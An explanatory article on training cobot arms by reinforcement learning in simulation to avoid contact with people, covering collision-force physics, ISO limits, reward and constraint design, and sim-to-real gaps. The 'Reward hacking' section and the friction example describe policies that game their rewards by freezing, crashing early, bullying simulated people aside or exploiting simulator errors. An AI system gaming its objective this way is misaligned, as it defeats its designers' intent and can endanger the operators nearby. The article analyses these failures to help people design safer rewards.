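# Training collaborative robots to avoid contact with people by reinforcement learning in simulation, and assuring the result

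## Collaborative robots, reinforcement learning and assurance cases

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot, usually a jointed arm, that shares a workspace with people. Conventional industrial robots stand in cages, which protect workers by keeping them out. A cobot has no cage, so it has to move in ways that don't harm people. Engineers usually program these movements by hand, but they can also be produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually learns a rule for choosing actions that score well. The program makes many mistakes while learning, so researchers train it in a simulator with simulated people, then transfer the finished rule to a real arm. Whoever installs the arm then has to show that it is safe for the people who will stand next to it, using a structured argument called an assurance case, or safety case.

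Cobots have spread over the past two decades, mainly because they make automation affordable for small batches and small firms (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). They can also take over the part of a job that exposes people to noise, heat or vibration, while the operator does the intricate assembly. Most have light structures, rounded edges and sensors that detect a touch, but these features do not make a cobot safe in every use, since it may be holding a blade. The tool, the load or the process is often more dangerous than the robot (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020, *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*). For that reason, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, drops the term "collaborative robot" and defines only collaborative applications. Hartmann,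 Hamříková and colleagues (2026) trace this change through both parts of the standard in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

### What contact can do

A moving robot arm can strike a person, or it can trap part of the body against something rigid, such as a table, a wall or a machine. A hand struck in free space recoils, and the force on it rises and falls within a fraction of a second, but a hand on a table cannot move away. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that someone clamped against a wall by a robot may be unable to get free even after the robot has stopped, so an emergency stop does not always end the harm.

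Zanella and colleagues work out the force of a collision from a simple model that ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative operation, also uses. Two masses meet with a spring between them. One mass, m_R, is the part of the robot's inertia that takes effect at the point of contact. The other, m_H, is the mass of the body part, and the spring, with stiffness k, represents the tissue. If the robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then an energy of ½mv² has gone into the tissue, where

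m = m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H).

A spring that has stored this energy pushes back with a force

F = v · √(k · m).

Force grows in proportion to speed, which means that a limit on force can be turned into a limit on speed.

Clamping sharply lowers the permissible speed. For the back of the hand, *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024) takes from the ISO standard a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and force limits of 280 newtons for a brief impact and 140 newtons for clamping. It sets the human mass at 5.6 kilograms, about the weight of an arm. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms, m is about 3.6 kilograms in free space, and the robot reaches the 280-newton limit at 0.54 metres per second. If the hand is on a table, it cannot recoil, so the calculation treats its mass as unlimited; m rises to 10 kilograms,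 the 140-newton limit applies, and the permissible speed drops to 0.16 metres per second. The same kind of calculation in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), for two commercial cobots that might pin a hand while descending to a table, gave 0.13 and 0.16 metres per second.

These limits mark the point where pain begins, well short of serious injury. They are based largely on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The study did not test impacts. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification multiplies the slow-pressure values by at least two, a factor that Zanella and colleagues consider consistent with the biomechanical evidence.

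### Keeping a distance, or limiting the force

Speed and separation monitoring is meant to prevent any contact with a moving robot. Sensors measure how far the person is from the arm, and the controller slows the arm as the gap closes, so that it stops before the person can reach it. The required gap depends on how fast the person might approach, how long the sensors and controller take to react, and how far the arm travels while braking.

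Power and force limiting allows contact and keeps its force and pressure below the limits for the part of the body concerned. Low speed, a light arm, soft padding and quick detection of a touch all help. The arm can go on working within reach of a person, but it can neither move fast nor carry much. In practice it also stops a lot. Rustler and colleagues note that industrial cobots are typically set to halt at any touch, however slight. When they let the arm estimate the force of each collision and carry on if the estimate lay under the limit, productivity in a mock pick-and-place task rose by more than 45%. (Their "people" were hanging buckets of stones and a force gauge on a table.)

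Each method needs an assumption about how people move. In separation monitoring, a person who approaches faster than the designers allowed for reaches the arm while it is still moving. The assumption is easier to miss in force limiting, where the speed v in the formula is the relative speed of robot and person. Rustler and colleagues follow the ISO method in assuming that the person is still. If the hand in the free-space example moves towards the arm at one metre per second, the relative speed becomes 1.54 metres per second and the force comes to about 800 newtons. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could possibly do to remain "safe" when somebody runs into it while it is standing still. They regard safety as a property of the whole situation, including the task and the person's actions, and hold that some chance of contact always remains even with careful motion planning.

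### The welding cell

A spot-welding cell from the CSI:Cobot project combines these methods in one workplace. Researchers at York and Sheffield ran the project to find ways to build confidence in uncaged cobots. In its last phase, the team worked with the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety, according to the University of York's *Confident Safety Integration for Cobots (CSI:Cobot)*. *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) describes the cell in detail. The original is in a British factory, and the University of Sheffield built a replica.

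The operator sets a workpiece down on a shared workbench. The robot arm picks it up, carries it to the spot welder, holds it there for the weld and brings it back, and the cycle repeats. A light barrier across the workbench triggers a stop if something, such as the operator's arm, crosses it while the robot or the welder is active. A rotating laser range finder detects intruders around the welder and triggers a slowdown, then an emergency stop as they come closer.

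A safety controller, software that runs on top of this work cycle, switches the cell between modes, including speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and the safety-rated monitored stop, in which the arm keeps its power but must stay still. In their hazard analysis, Gleirscher and colleagues match four situations with responses.

| Situation | Response | When normal work resumes |
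|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | Monitored stop | Operator has left the workbench |
| Operator is at the workbench while the robot is elsewhere | Power and force limiting, if the robot brings a workpiece over | Operator has left the workbench |
| Operator enters the guarded area while the robot or welder is active | Welder off, speed and separation monitoring, operator told to leave | Operator has left the area |
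| Operator is close to the welding spot while robot and welder are working | Welder off, monitored stop | Operator has left and the cell has gone through a reset |

The project obtained this controller without reinforcement learning. The engineers wrote a stochastic model of the cell, which lists its possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each outcome, including operator errors. Software then searched the possible controllers for ones that were both safe and productive, and a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities across all the behaviour a model allows, tested them against the safety requirements. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) words a typical requirement as a limit on the probability of a given accident. Finally, the team ran the controller's code in a digital twin, a detailed simulation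 of the cell, because Covid restrictions kept them away from the real one. The model checker's results are proved only for the model, and whether they hold in the factory depends partly on whether the model is right about the kinds of errors real operators make and roughly how often they make them.

The synthesised controller decides when the cell should stop, slow down or resume, but it does not plan the arm's path. A reinforcement learner could do that, moving the arm between the workbench and the welder and adapting to what the operator is doing.

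### One step of a learning arm

Suppose the arm is halfway to the welder and its controller picks a new movement twenty times a second. At each step the controller receives an observation made up of the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the workpiece, and sensor data about the operator, such as the distance to her nearest hand. The observation covers only part of the state, which is the full condition of the cell at that moment. The state also includes things no sensor detects, for instance that she is about to reach for a part she has dropped. The controller turns the observation into an action, perhaps a target speed for each joint. The arm and the operator move, and a twentieth of a second later the cell is in its next state. The learner then receives a reward, a single number that might be 0.1 for getting closer to the welder or −10 for touching the operator.

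The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Nowadays it is usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the numbers inside it. The aim is a high total of rewards over time, and most methods count later rewards for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99 and twenty steps a second, a collision penalty of 10 counts as 8.2 if the collision is one second away and only 1.3 if it is ten seconds away. Training with this discount therefore strongly discourages a move that is about to cause a collision, but only weakly discourages one that leads to a collision ten seconds later.

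An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from picking up the workpiece to delivering it, unless a collision or a time limit ends it sooner. Training takes many episodes because the policy is useless at the start and the learner can tell good actions from bad ones only by trying them. Trying actions whose results the learner does not yet know is called exploration. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out that a robot learning beside people must perform undesirable actions as well as desirable ones, and that some of the undesirable actions will break safety requirements. They conclude that this is intolerable with an operator within reach. Using simulated people removes that danger from training.

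Simulation eases a second difficulty that Eder and colleagues raise. Safety assessment of the kind in ISO/TS 15066 requires the hardware, software, task and workplace to be in their final form before work starts, but a robot that keeps learning on the factory floor never reaches a final form. If the developers finish training in the simulator and freeze the policy, they can assess a fixed system, though the assessment must cover people who were not part of the training.

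### From a test score to an assurance case

An assurance case has four parts. The claim states what is supposed to be true, for example that the arm in the welding cell will not injure the operator while it moves workpieces. The context specifies the conditions under which the claim is meant to hold, such as the cell, the gripper, the top speed and the presence of one trained adult at the workbench. The evidence includes test records, force measurements and proofs. The argument explains why such evidence supports the claim in that context, normally by splitting the claim into smaller ones. These might be that the policy keeps the arm away from the operator, that the safety controller stops the arm when the policy fails to do so, and that the light barrier detects a hand.

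A test score is only one piece of evidence in an assurance case. If a policy completes 10,000 simulated episodes without touching anyone, this establishes that it avoided those simulated people in that simulator. Applying the result to a real operator needs evidence that the real arm brakes as the simulated one does, that the real sensors detect what the simulated ones detected, and that the simulated people did the things operators do. If none of them bent down for a dropped part, the episodes give no direct evidence of what the arm would do when an operator does. A count of contacts also misses some hazards. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, an analysis of a generic cobot for the University of York, Lesage lists an arm that takes hold of a component before the operator has let go, and one that releases a component before it is secure.

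Eder and colleagues add that people working beside a robot need grounds for trusting it before they begin, which no score can provide by itself. A robot could go its whole working life without hurting anyone and still not meet this requirement. A policy that has only been run with simulated people has no record with real ones, so something else must justify concluding from its contact-free behaviour in simulation that real people will be safe.

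## How rewards and constraints teach a robot to avoid contact

A reinforcement learner has only its reward to go on, so somebody has to turn "carry the workpiece to the welder and keep clear of the operator" into a number for every step. For the welding arm, the reward might look like this:

r = a·(D_before − D_after) + b·[delivered] − C·[contact] − k·(1 + v/v_max)·max(0, 1 − h/h_safe) − t

A term in square brackets is 1 if the event happens during the step and 0 otherwise. D is the distance to the welder, so the arm earns a small reward for each centimetre of progress, and it earns a larger reward, b, on delivery. Touching the operator subtracts C. The next term depends on h, the gap between the arm and the nearest part of her body. It is zero while the gap exceeds a margin h_safe, perhaps 30 centimetres. Inside the margin it grows as the gap shrinks, and it doubles if the arm is moving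 at its top speed v_max. The last term, t, is a small penalty for every step, so a slow delivery scores less than a quick one.

Published reward functions have much the same parts. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists collision penalties, arrival rewards and penalties for coming uncomfortably close, and notes that some designers penalise hitting a pedestrian more heavily than hitting a wall. The wheeled robot in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) receives 1 for reaching its goal, −0.5 for touching a person and −0.05 for touching an obstacle. It also loses up to 0.025 for each quarter of a second it spends within 20 centimetres of somebody. The speed factor in the formula above comes from *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), which also uses a wheeled robot.

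### How a penalty reaches earlier actions

The contact penalty arrives when it is too late to do anything about the contact. The mistake may lie half a second back, when the arm began to swing towards the workbench. Reinforcement learning deals with this delay through the value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a given state if the robot follows its current policy. After each step, the learner compares its old estimate for the state with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state, and corrects the old estimate by part of the difference:

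V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old state, s′ the new one, γ the discount factor, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction.

In an invented example, the arm passes through state A, then state B, and then hits the operator, which brings a penalty of 10. The values of both states start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.5, and there is no discounting. The first collision lowers the value of B to −5 and leaves A at zero. On the second run, A leads to a state worth −5, so A drops to −2.5, and the collision lowers B to −7.5. With more runs, both values approach −10, and the values of the states before A start to fall too. Actions that lead towards A now score worse than actions that lead elsewhere, so training makes the arm choose them less often.

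Learning from a penalty on contact alone requires collisions, usually a great many. A penalty for closeness gives the learner feedback the first time the arm comes near the operator. It is also larger for passing one millimetre from her hand than for passing at ten centimetres, whereas a contact penalty is the same for both.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured how much this matters. A simulated arm had to reach a goal behind two upright pillars of 3-centimetre radius. The policy received no information about the pillars, but their layout hardly changed, so it could learn from the reward where they stood. The reward was minus the distance to the goal, plus 5 on arrival, plus a progress term, minus 0.05 for every step, and minus 0.2 for every step spent inside a pillar, which the simulated arm could pass through. Small terms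 discouraged jerky motion and climbing over the pillars. The closeness term, with a weight of 1.5, rose from zero at 8 centimetres from a pillar to its full value at the surface.

The trained arm kept at least 47.9 millimetres from the pillars on average with the closeness term, and 9.6 millimetres without it. With pillars of the radius used in training, both versions reached the goal safely in more than 92% of attempts. Hao then widened the pillars to a radius of 5.5 centimetres without retraining either version. The version with the closeness term reached the goal safely in 89.4% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for the version without it. The closeness term also eliminated collisions during training after a median of 15,000 steps instead of 127,500. However, it made the path about 19% longer, and the arm failed to reach some of the goals.

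Increasing the contact penalty worked much less well. Multiplying it by 25 left the clearance at 9.9 millimetres, and multiplying it by 50 raised the clearance to 17.3 millimetres, with large differences between training runs. A path that barely misses the pillar avoids the penalty, however large the penalty is.

Hao's pillars drifted by no more than 15 millimetres, and the learned margin was a fixed distance. That margin would do little to protect a person, because a hand moving at one metre per second covers 48 millimetres in about a twentieth of a second, a single step of the welding arm's controller. Some designs make the penalty rise steeply just before contact. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) does this by dividing by the remaining distance, but the paper notes that this provides no formal guarantee of safety.

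### The price of a contact

Suppose the welding arm has two paths to the welder (the numbers are invented). The short path runs past the operator, takes 2 seconds and has a 0.02 probability of touching her. The long path takes 3 seconds and has a probability of 0.001. Each second costs 1 and a contact costs C, so the average scores are

short path: −2 − 0.02·C

long path: −3 − 0.001·C

The long path scores better once 0.019·C exceeds 1, which happens when the penalty C is above about 53. With a penalty of 50, the trained arm takes the short path and touches the operator on one trip in fifty. With a penalty of 60, it takes the long path and touches her on one trip in a thousand. Raising the penalty to 10,000 does not reduce contact further, because the arm has no third path.

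*Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a collision penalty of 200 as an "absolute safety override", because the robot can earn at most 50 for keeping close to the person it follows. But the robot can still gain by risking a collision, since a manoeuvre that earns an extra 50 increases its expected reward as long as it adds less than 25 percentage points to the chance of a collision.

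The contact probabilities also depend on how the simulated people behave. If they reach across the short path less often than real operators do, the contact probability there might be 0.005 in training instead of 0.02. The break-even penalty then rises from 53 to 250. If an engineer has set the penalty to 100 to be on the safe side, the arm learns to take the short path and touches real operators four times as often as it touched simulated ones.

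Grieco (2024) trained a robot to make a similar choice. An algorithm computed a set of feasible paths in advance, and the policy learned which to follow and when to switch, based on the worker's position. After training and testing the policy in simulation, Grieco validated it on a GoFa robot arm.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

It is hard to say how many seconds a contact is worth. An engineer may find it easier to say how often contact is tolerable, and a constrained Markov decision process allows her to do that. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a learning problem, with its states, actions, probabilities and rewards.) The constrained version takes contact out of the reward and counts it as a separate cost. The learner then looks for the policy π that has

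the highest J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost, and d the limit.

The common method of solving this, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out, turns the cost back into a penalty but lets the training find its size. The learner trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. Meanwhile λ, the Lagrange multiplier, changes as follows:

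λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d))

The small number η sets how quickly the multiplier changes. The multiplier tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and to fall while the policy stays within it (*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026)).

In the two-path example, let the cost be 1 for each contact and the limit 0.005 contacts per trip. At first λ is zero and the arm takes the short path. Its contact rate of 0.02 is over the limit, so λ climbs. Once λ passes 53 the long path scores better, the contact rate drops to 0.001, and λ comes down again. It ends up hovering around 53, the break-even price from before, where the two paths score the same and the arm can alternate between them. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the problem over stochastic policies, which may choose at random, so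 a mixture is allowed. If the arm takes the short path on a share q of its trips, the limit requires

0.02·q + 0.001·(1 − q) ≤ 0.005,

which gives q ≤ 0.21. The best policy under this limit therefore still takes the short path about 21% of the time. On each of those trips the operator faces four times the risk that the limit appears to permit.

*PPO-EAL* (2026) adds a penalty that grows with the square of any excess over the limit, to make training converge more smoothly. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead restricts each update, searching for a small change to the policy that improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit.

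None of this forbids contact. With a fixed penalty, the arm can still make contact whenever the time saved outweighs the penalty. With a limit above zero, it may touch people up to the permitted rate. If the engineer sets the limit at zero, neither path in the example satisfies it, and λ rises for ever while the arm keeps to the long path. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting, and that the method should not be confused with a hard safety filter.

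The limit also applies to an average, which can hide a serious risk to a few people. If nineteen out of twenty simulated operators never come near the arm, and the arm touches the twentieth on one trip in ten, the average is 0.005 and the policy passes. For robot hands, *MDPO* (2026) adds limits on the cost at individual steps, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for a dangerous moment. The policy still has to learn to meet these limits, though, and may not have learned to do so in situations missing from its training.

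### Reward hacking

A policy can also earn a high reward in a way its designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. The simplest case is freezing. Suppose the arm in the two-path example can also stay still until the episode times out after ten seconds. It then loses 10 points of reward but has no risk of contact, so staying still scores better than the long path once 0.001·C exceeds 7. The penalty of 10,000, which did not help before, now produces an arm that never leaves the workbench. A contact limit of zero has the same effect, because λ eventually exceeds 7,000.

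Designers counter this by penalizing elapsed time or rewarding speed. *Socially Integrated Navigation* (2024) trained a wheeled robot with and without a reward for velocity. All 15 training runs with the reward produced a policy that completed the task, compared with only one run without it.

Ending the episode at the first contact can lead to more collisions than letting it continue. When Hao ended episodes this way in preliminary runs, without the closeness term, the collision rate in training went to 100%. The reward may explain why. An arm that hovers 20 centimetres from the goal loses 0.25 at every step, whereas one that hits a pillar loses 0.2 once and the episode ends. Until the learner has discovered how to reach the goal, it loses the least by crashing.

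Other formulas have similar gaps, at least on paper. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* penalizes the robot more for running out of time than for letting a pedestrian walk into it, because the robot is not entirely to blame for such a collision. A robot about to run out of time would therefore get a higher reward by standing in somebody's way. In *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026), the reward multiplies the arm's distance from its goal by a factor that changes in a collision. Close to the goal, the collision penalty is almost zero because the distance is almost zero. If the goal were a shared workbench, the penalty for contact would be smallest where the operator has her hands.

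In the worst case, a cobot avoids contact only because the person moves out of its way. Suppose the simulated operators always step back when the arm comes within 30 centimetres (again an invented example). The robot can then learn to clear the short path by driving straight at them. It never incurs the contact penalty, incurs the closeness penalty only briefly, and has no collisions in testing. A real operator bent over a part will not step back. A milder version of this problem occurred with the wheeled robots in *Socially Integrated Navigation*, where one policy improved the robot's own navigation, but the people around it lost time and had the robot in their personal space more often. The developers noticed because they measured the effects on people as well as the robot's performance.

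### Early experiments with arms

El-Shamouty and colleagues were among the first to express a shared task and its safety requirements as a reinforcement learning problem, in *Towards Safe Human-Robot Collaboration Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning within a Human-Robot Disassembly Environment* (2022), Elguea-Aguinaco, Serrano-Muñoz and colleagues objected that the simulated people in that earlier work moved at random, regardless of which movements might be dangerous.

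In a study from the universities of Mondragon and Aalborg, a robot arm learned to pull a peg out of a slot towards the side away from a worker's hand. The arm earned reward for moving the peg and lost some for taking time and for moving towards the hand. Extracting the peg earned 200 and ended the episode. The penalty was 100 for coming within 20 centimetres of the hand, using too much force, twisting the peg or running out of time. During training the hand stayed in one place apart from some random jitter. When the researchers tested the best policy with hand movements recorded in virtual reality, its success rate fell from 87.8% to 76.3%. The peg stayed in the slot in nearly all the failures and came out on the worker's side in less than 3% of them.

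Elguea-Aguinaco and colleagues performed 1,200 extractions on two real arms with a worker's hand nearby and recorded no collisions. The hand was moving in half of the extractions. This result is encouraging, but the task made avoidance fairly easy because the arm could always finish by moving away from the person.

### A reward with safety rules built in

Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, wrote part of a safety standard into the reward. They added safety terms to a conventional reward for grasping a cube, which adds a bonus for a successful grasp and subtracts the distance to the cube and a penalty for a failed grasp.

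| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Successful grasp | +5, with a further grip term weighted 10 |
| Collision with the workcell | −5 |
| Contact with the obstacle | −0.5 |
| Joint moves faster than its limit | −0.5 |
| Collision at more than 250 mm/s, a speed taken from ISO 10218 | −0.5 |
| Bumping the cube | −0.01 |
| Failed grasp | −0.01 |

The reward also penalized commanding a position for which the software could find no joint angles. The obstacle was a fixed bar. No person took part, and the team left avoiding moving people to future work. They trained each policy in simulation for about 2.2 million steps without the bar and 6.5 million with it, then transferred it to a real UR5 arm without further training. They tested the real arm 20 times in each setting, although the printed rates for the setting with the bar fit 19 tests.

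| On the real arm | No bar, conventional | No bar, safety-driven | Bar, conventional | Bar, safety-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful grasps | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Successful grasps that kept to the safety rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Collisions per test | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Contacts with the bar per test | – | – | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Speed violations per test | 0.20 | 1.05 | 0.26 | 2.05 |
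| Force during collision (N) | 34.9 | 37.1 | 24.1 | 32.0 |

Abbas and colleagues report that their method did better by 16.5% in simulation and 2.5% on the real arm. These figures match the average percentage-point gain in grasps that followed the safety rules. On the real arm, 2.5 points is one extra grasp. The safety-driven policy hit the bar less often, but it broke the speed limit far more often in both settings and collided with more force. Without the bar, it also collided twice as often. The researchers attribute the differences in speed and force to the simulator's physics engine, and they still assign both policies a safety integrity level, which grades the reliability of safety functions.

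The reward weights may be part of the problem. The penalty for touching the bar is a tenth of the basic grasp reward, so a policy can touch it nine times on the way to a grasp and still have a positive total reward. That penalty would be very low if the bar stood for a person's arm. In simulation, the safety-driven policy averaged 14 bar contacts per test, compared with 17.5 for the conventional one.

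### When the task requires contact

An arm that takes a screw from someone's palm will probably touch the hand, so a penalty for contact would teach it to avoid the task. For tasks that require contact, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines safety largely by limits on the force, how quickly it changes and how long it lasts. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward based on this idea, with a force limit of 50 newtons.

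The arm loses more reward the farther it is from the hand, and gains 500 on reaching the object. When it touches the hand with force F, a safety term adds 50 − F, which is positive for a gentle touch and negative when F exceeds the limit of 50. Two more terms favour smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand. The simulated hand is a flat plate weighing half a kilogram, placed in a new position for each episode.

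With the reaching term alone, the arm exceeded 50 newtons of force in 52% of runs. Adding the safety term cut this to 13%, and the full reward cut it to 0.2%. Doubling the safety term's weight without the two motion terms made the arm overly cautious. Mulkana and colleagues then compared the version trained with the full reward against two constrained learners over 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Method | Success | Runs over 50 N |
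|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.7% (87.17% in the results table) | 0.2% |
| CPO | 33.3% | 2.41% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, which uses the multiplier λ | 55.6% | 0.2% |

ContactRL thus succeeded far more often than SAC-Lagrangian but was no safer. Elsewhere the paper gives ContactRL's violation rate as one in 1,000 episodes, or 0.1%. The reward does not strictly enforce the force limit either. In the final version the safety term has a weight of 2, so a contact that earns the bonus of 500 still yields a net gain, ignoring other terms, until the force reaches 300 newtons. The arm rarely exceeded 50 newtons as a result of training, but the reward formula does not ensure this.

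For the tests with people, the team added a separate safety layer that capped the arm's kinetic energy at 0.3 joules. Twelve participants each held out five kinds of object in two positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The measured force stayed below 10 newtons throughout. The learned policy's contribution is hard to isolate, because the cap was always on, the participants had instructions to be careful, and some of them moved their hands slightly to help the gripper. The cap alone cannot explain the low forces, because it allows speeds of about 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the collision formula in the previous section, with the stiffness given there for the back of the hand, predicts a force of about 125 newtons on a half-kilogram hand.

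### Leaving avoidance to a conventional planner

A robot can also learn to stay out of people's way while a conventional motion planner handles collision avoidance. In *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation* (Liu, de Winter and colleagues, 2025), a person and a robot arm clear blocks from the same table. The learned policy decides only where the arm should go next for a block. The planner works out the path, keeps checking it against the position of the person's arms, and finds a new one if they block it. The policy learns to choose spots away from the person because it earns reward for each block it clears and loses some for choosing a spot the person occupies, for every new path the planner has to find, and for choosing a spot far from any block.

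Liu and colleagues ran this policy and three simpler rules 20 times each. The rules picked blocks at random, in a fixed order, or from those free at the moment. The learned policy chose occupied spots less often and needed fewer new paths. The person's simulated arms moved around a centre that changed each episode, and the policy kept its advantage when they could move anywhere over the table. With this division of labour, a policy that has learned the wrong thing about people mostly wastes time, provided the planner can detect the person's arms and respond fast enough.

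## Why the learner explores in simulation

A conventional planner can avoid people from its first run, but a policy that has to learn avoidance starts without that ability because the numbers in its network are arbitrary before training. Some training methods do not use the network at first. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, made the first 5,000 actions of training random. Each action gave every joint of a simulated arm a new target up to 23 degrees away. At five actions a second, this phase lasts about 17 minutes.

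The actions stay partly random after that. The policy outputs an average action and a spread, and the arm carries out a random draw around the average. According to AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), draws of this kind can break safety constraints, which on a real robot often means a major system failure. Thumm and Althoff's algorithm, soft actor-critic, encourages the spread by adding a bonus to the reward at every step:

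r + α·H(π)

H is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy's choices are more varied, and α was 0.2. Without some variety, the learner might settle on the first behaviour that earned any reward and never find a better one.

An arm that learns by trial and error learns what leads to contact by causing it. A contact penalty cannot change the policy until a contact has happened, and even with a penalty for getting too close, Hao's arm hit the pillars early in training.

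### The training loop

Thumm and Althoff's training shows how this works in practice.

1. **Reset.** The simulator returns the arm to its starting position and draws a new goal for it.
2. **Sample a human motion.** The simulator sets up the person's movement for the episode. Here it was always the same recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench, shifted by up to 20 centimetres in each horizontal direction and by up to a second in time.
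3. **Act.** The policy receives the arm's joint angles and speeds, the goal, and the positions of the gripper and of the person's head and wrists. It outputs a target angle for each joint.
4. **Step the physics.** The simulator works out the arm's motion in steps of one millisecond, 200 for each action, while the recording of the person plays on.
5. **Score.** The reward is 0 if the arm has reached the goal and −1 if it has not.
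6. **Store.** The old state, the action, the reward and the new state go into a memory called the replay buffer. The program also stores four copies in which it replaces the goal with a position that the arm reached later in the episode. Even a failed attempt then contains examples of reaching something.
7. **Update.** The learner draws random batches of 128 stored steps and uses them to adjust its networks.

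Acting, stepping and scoring repeat until the arm reaches the goal, collides, or has taken 100 actions. Storing and updating happen at the end of the episode. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a collection of simulated tasks for cobots, runs a similar cycle and can add a collision check and a safety layer between the action and the physics simulation.

### The cost in collisions

Thumm and Althoff trained a robot arm in simulation for 200 epochs of 30 episodes, or 6,000 episodes. Each episode had at most 100 actions of 0.2 seconds, so training covered at most 33 hours of motion. Without a safety layer, the moving arm hit the simulated person in about 20% of episodes. That is about 1,200 dangerous collisions, or an average of at least one every 100 seconds of motion. In a second task, where the person stood in the arm's shortest path, the arm collided with them in almost every episode during the first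 half of training and in about a quarter of episodes after that, for a total of more than 3,000 collisions.

A better reward might have lowered these numbers. The reward did not penalize collisions, and because a collision ended the episode, the arm also avoided the remaining −1 rewards. Thumm and Althoff tried a large collision penalty, but it did not improve training.

Even if none of the collisions caused an injury, few people could take part for as long as training takes. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) trained simulated robots for tasks such as feeding and washing people. Each of their eight policies needed 50,000 episodes of 20 seconds, which is nearly 12 days without a break. Thumm and Althoff's simulation ran about five times faster than real time, so 33 hours of motion took about seven hours to simulate. Some simulators run thousands of robots at once, as Aljalbout,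 Xing and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats safe exploration as unnecessary when a policy trains in a simulator but essential when it learns in the real environment.

### What simulators get wrong about the robot

The policy has now learned to control a simulated arm. Simulators usually model the arm's basic structure accurately, but they simplify much of the rest. Aljalbout and colleagues list many of these simplifications.

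| | Typical simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid bodies that touch at points | Materials deform, stick and slip |
| Detecting a collision | Simplified shapes, checked at intervals | Actual shapes in continuous motion |
| Motors | Full torque at once | Lag, and play in the gears |
| Communication | Nearly perfect | Delays and lost messages |
| Sensor noise | Random errors of a fixed size | Errors that vary with distance, surface, light and motion |
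| Safety functions | Often missing | Virtual walls, protective stops |

Some of these differences reduce the distance the arm keeps from people. If the real sensors and controller take a tenth of a second longer to respond than the simulated ones, a hand approaching at one metre per second is 10 centimetres closer than the policy's observation indicates. A learned margin of 30 centimetres is then really 20. The last row also matters, because a policy trained for the welding cell without the light barrier's stops would first encounter one on the factory floor.

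In *Cross-Entropy Optimization of Physically Grounded Task and Motion Plans* (2025), a physical robot took 35 seconds to complete a pick-and-place task that took 21 seconds in simulation, because of friction with the ground and weaker motors. It still carried out the plan found in simulation.

A policy can exploit a simulator's errors, just as it can exploit a badly written reward. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) examines an earlier training set-up that gave the gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100, far above that of ordinary materials. Any squeeze then held an object fixed between the pads, so the policy learned grasps that could not work in reality. A real gripper would drop the part, which is a separate hazard to a nearby operator. The high friction did make training easier. In initial experiments, policies trained from scratch at low friction did not learn the task at all, so the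 researchers chose a coefficient of 2 as a compromise.

### Training on many slightly different robots

Developers can narrow the gap by measuring the real robot's friction, delays and other properties and setting the simulator to match. They usually handle the remaining uncertainty with domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws the uncertain quantities at random from set ranges. The policy therefore trains on many slightly different robots, and if it works on all of them, it is more likely to work on the real one.

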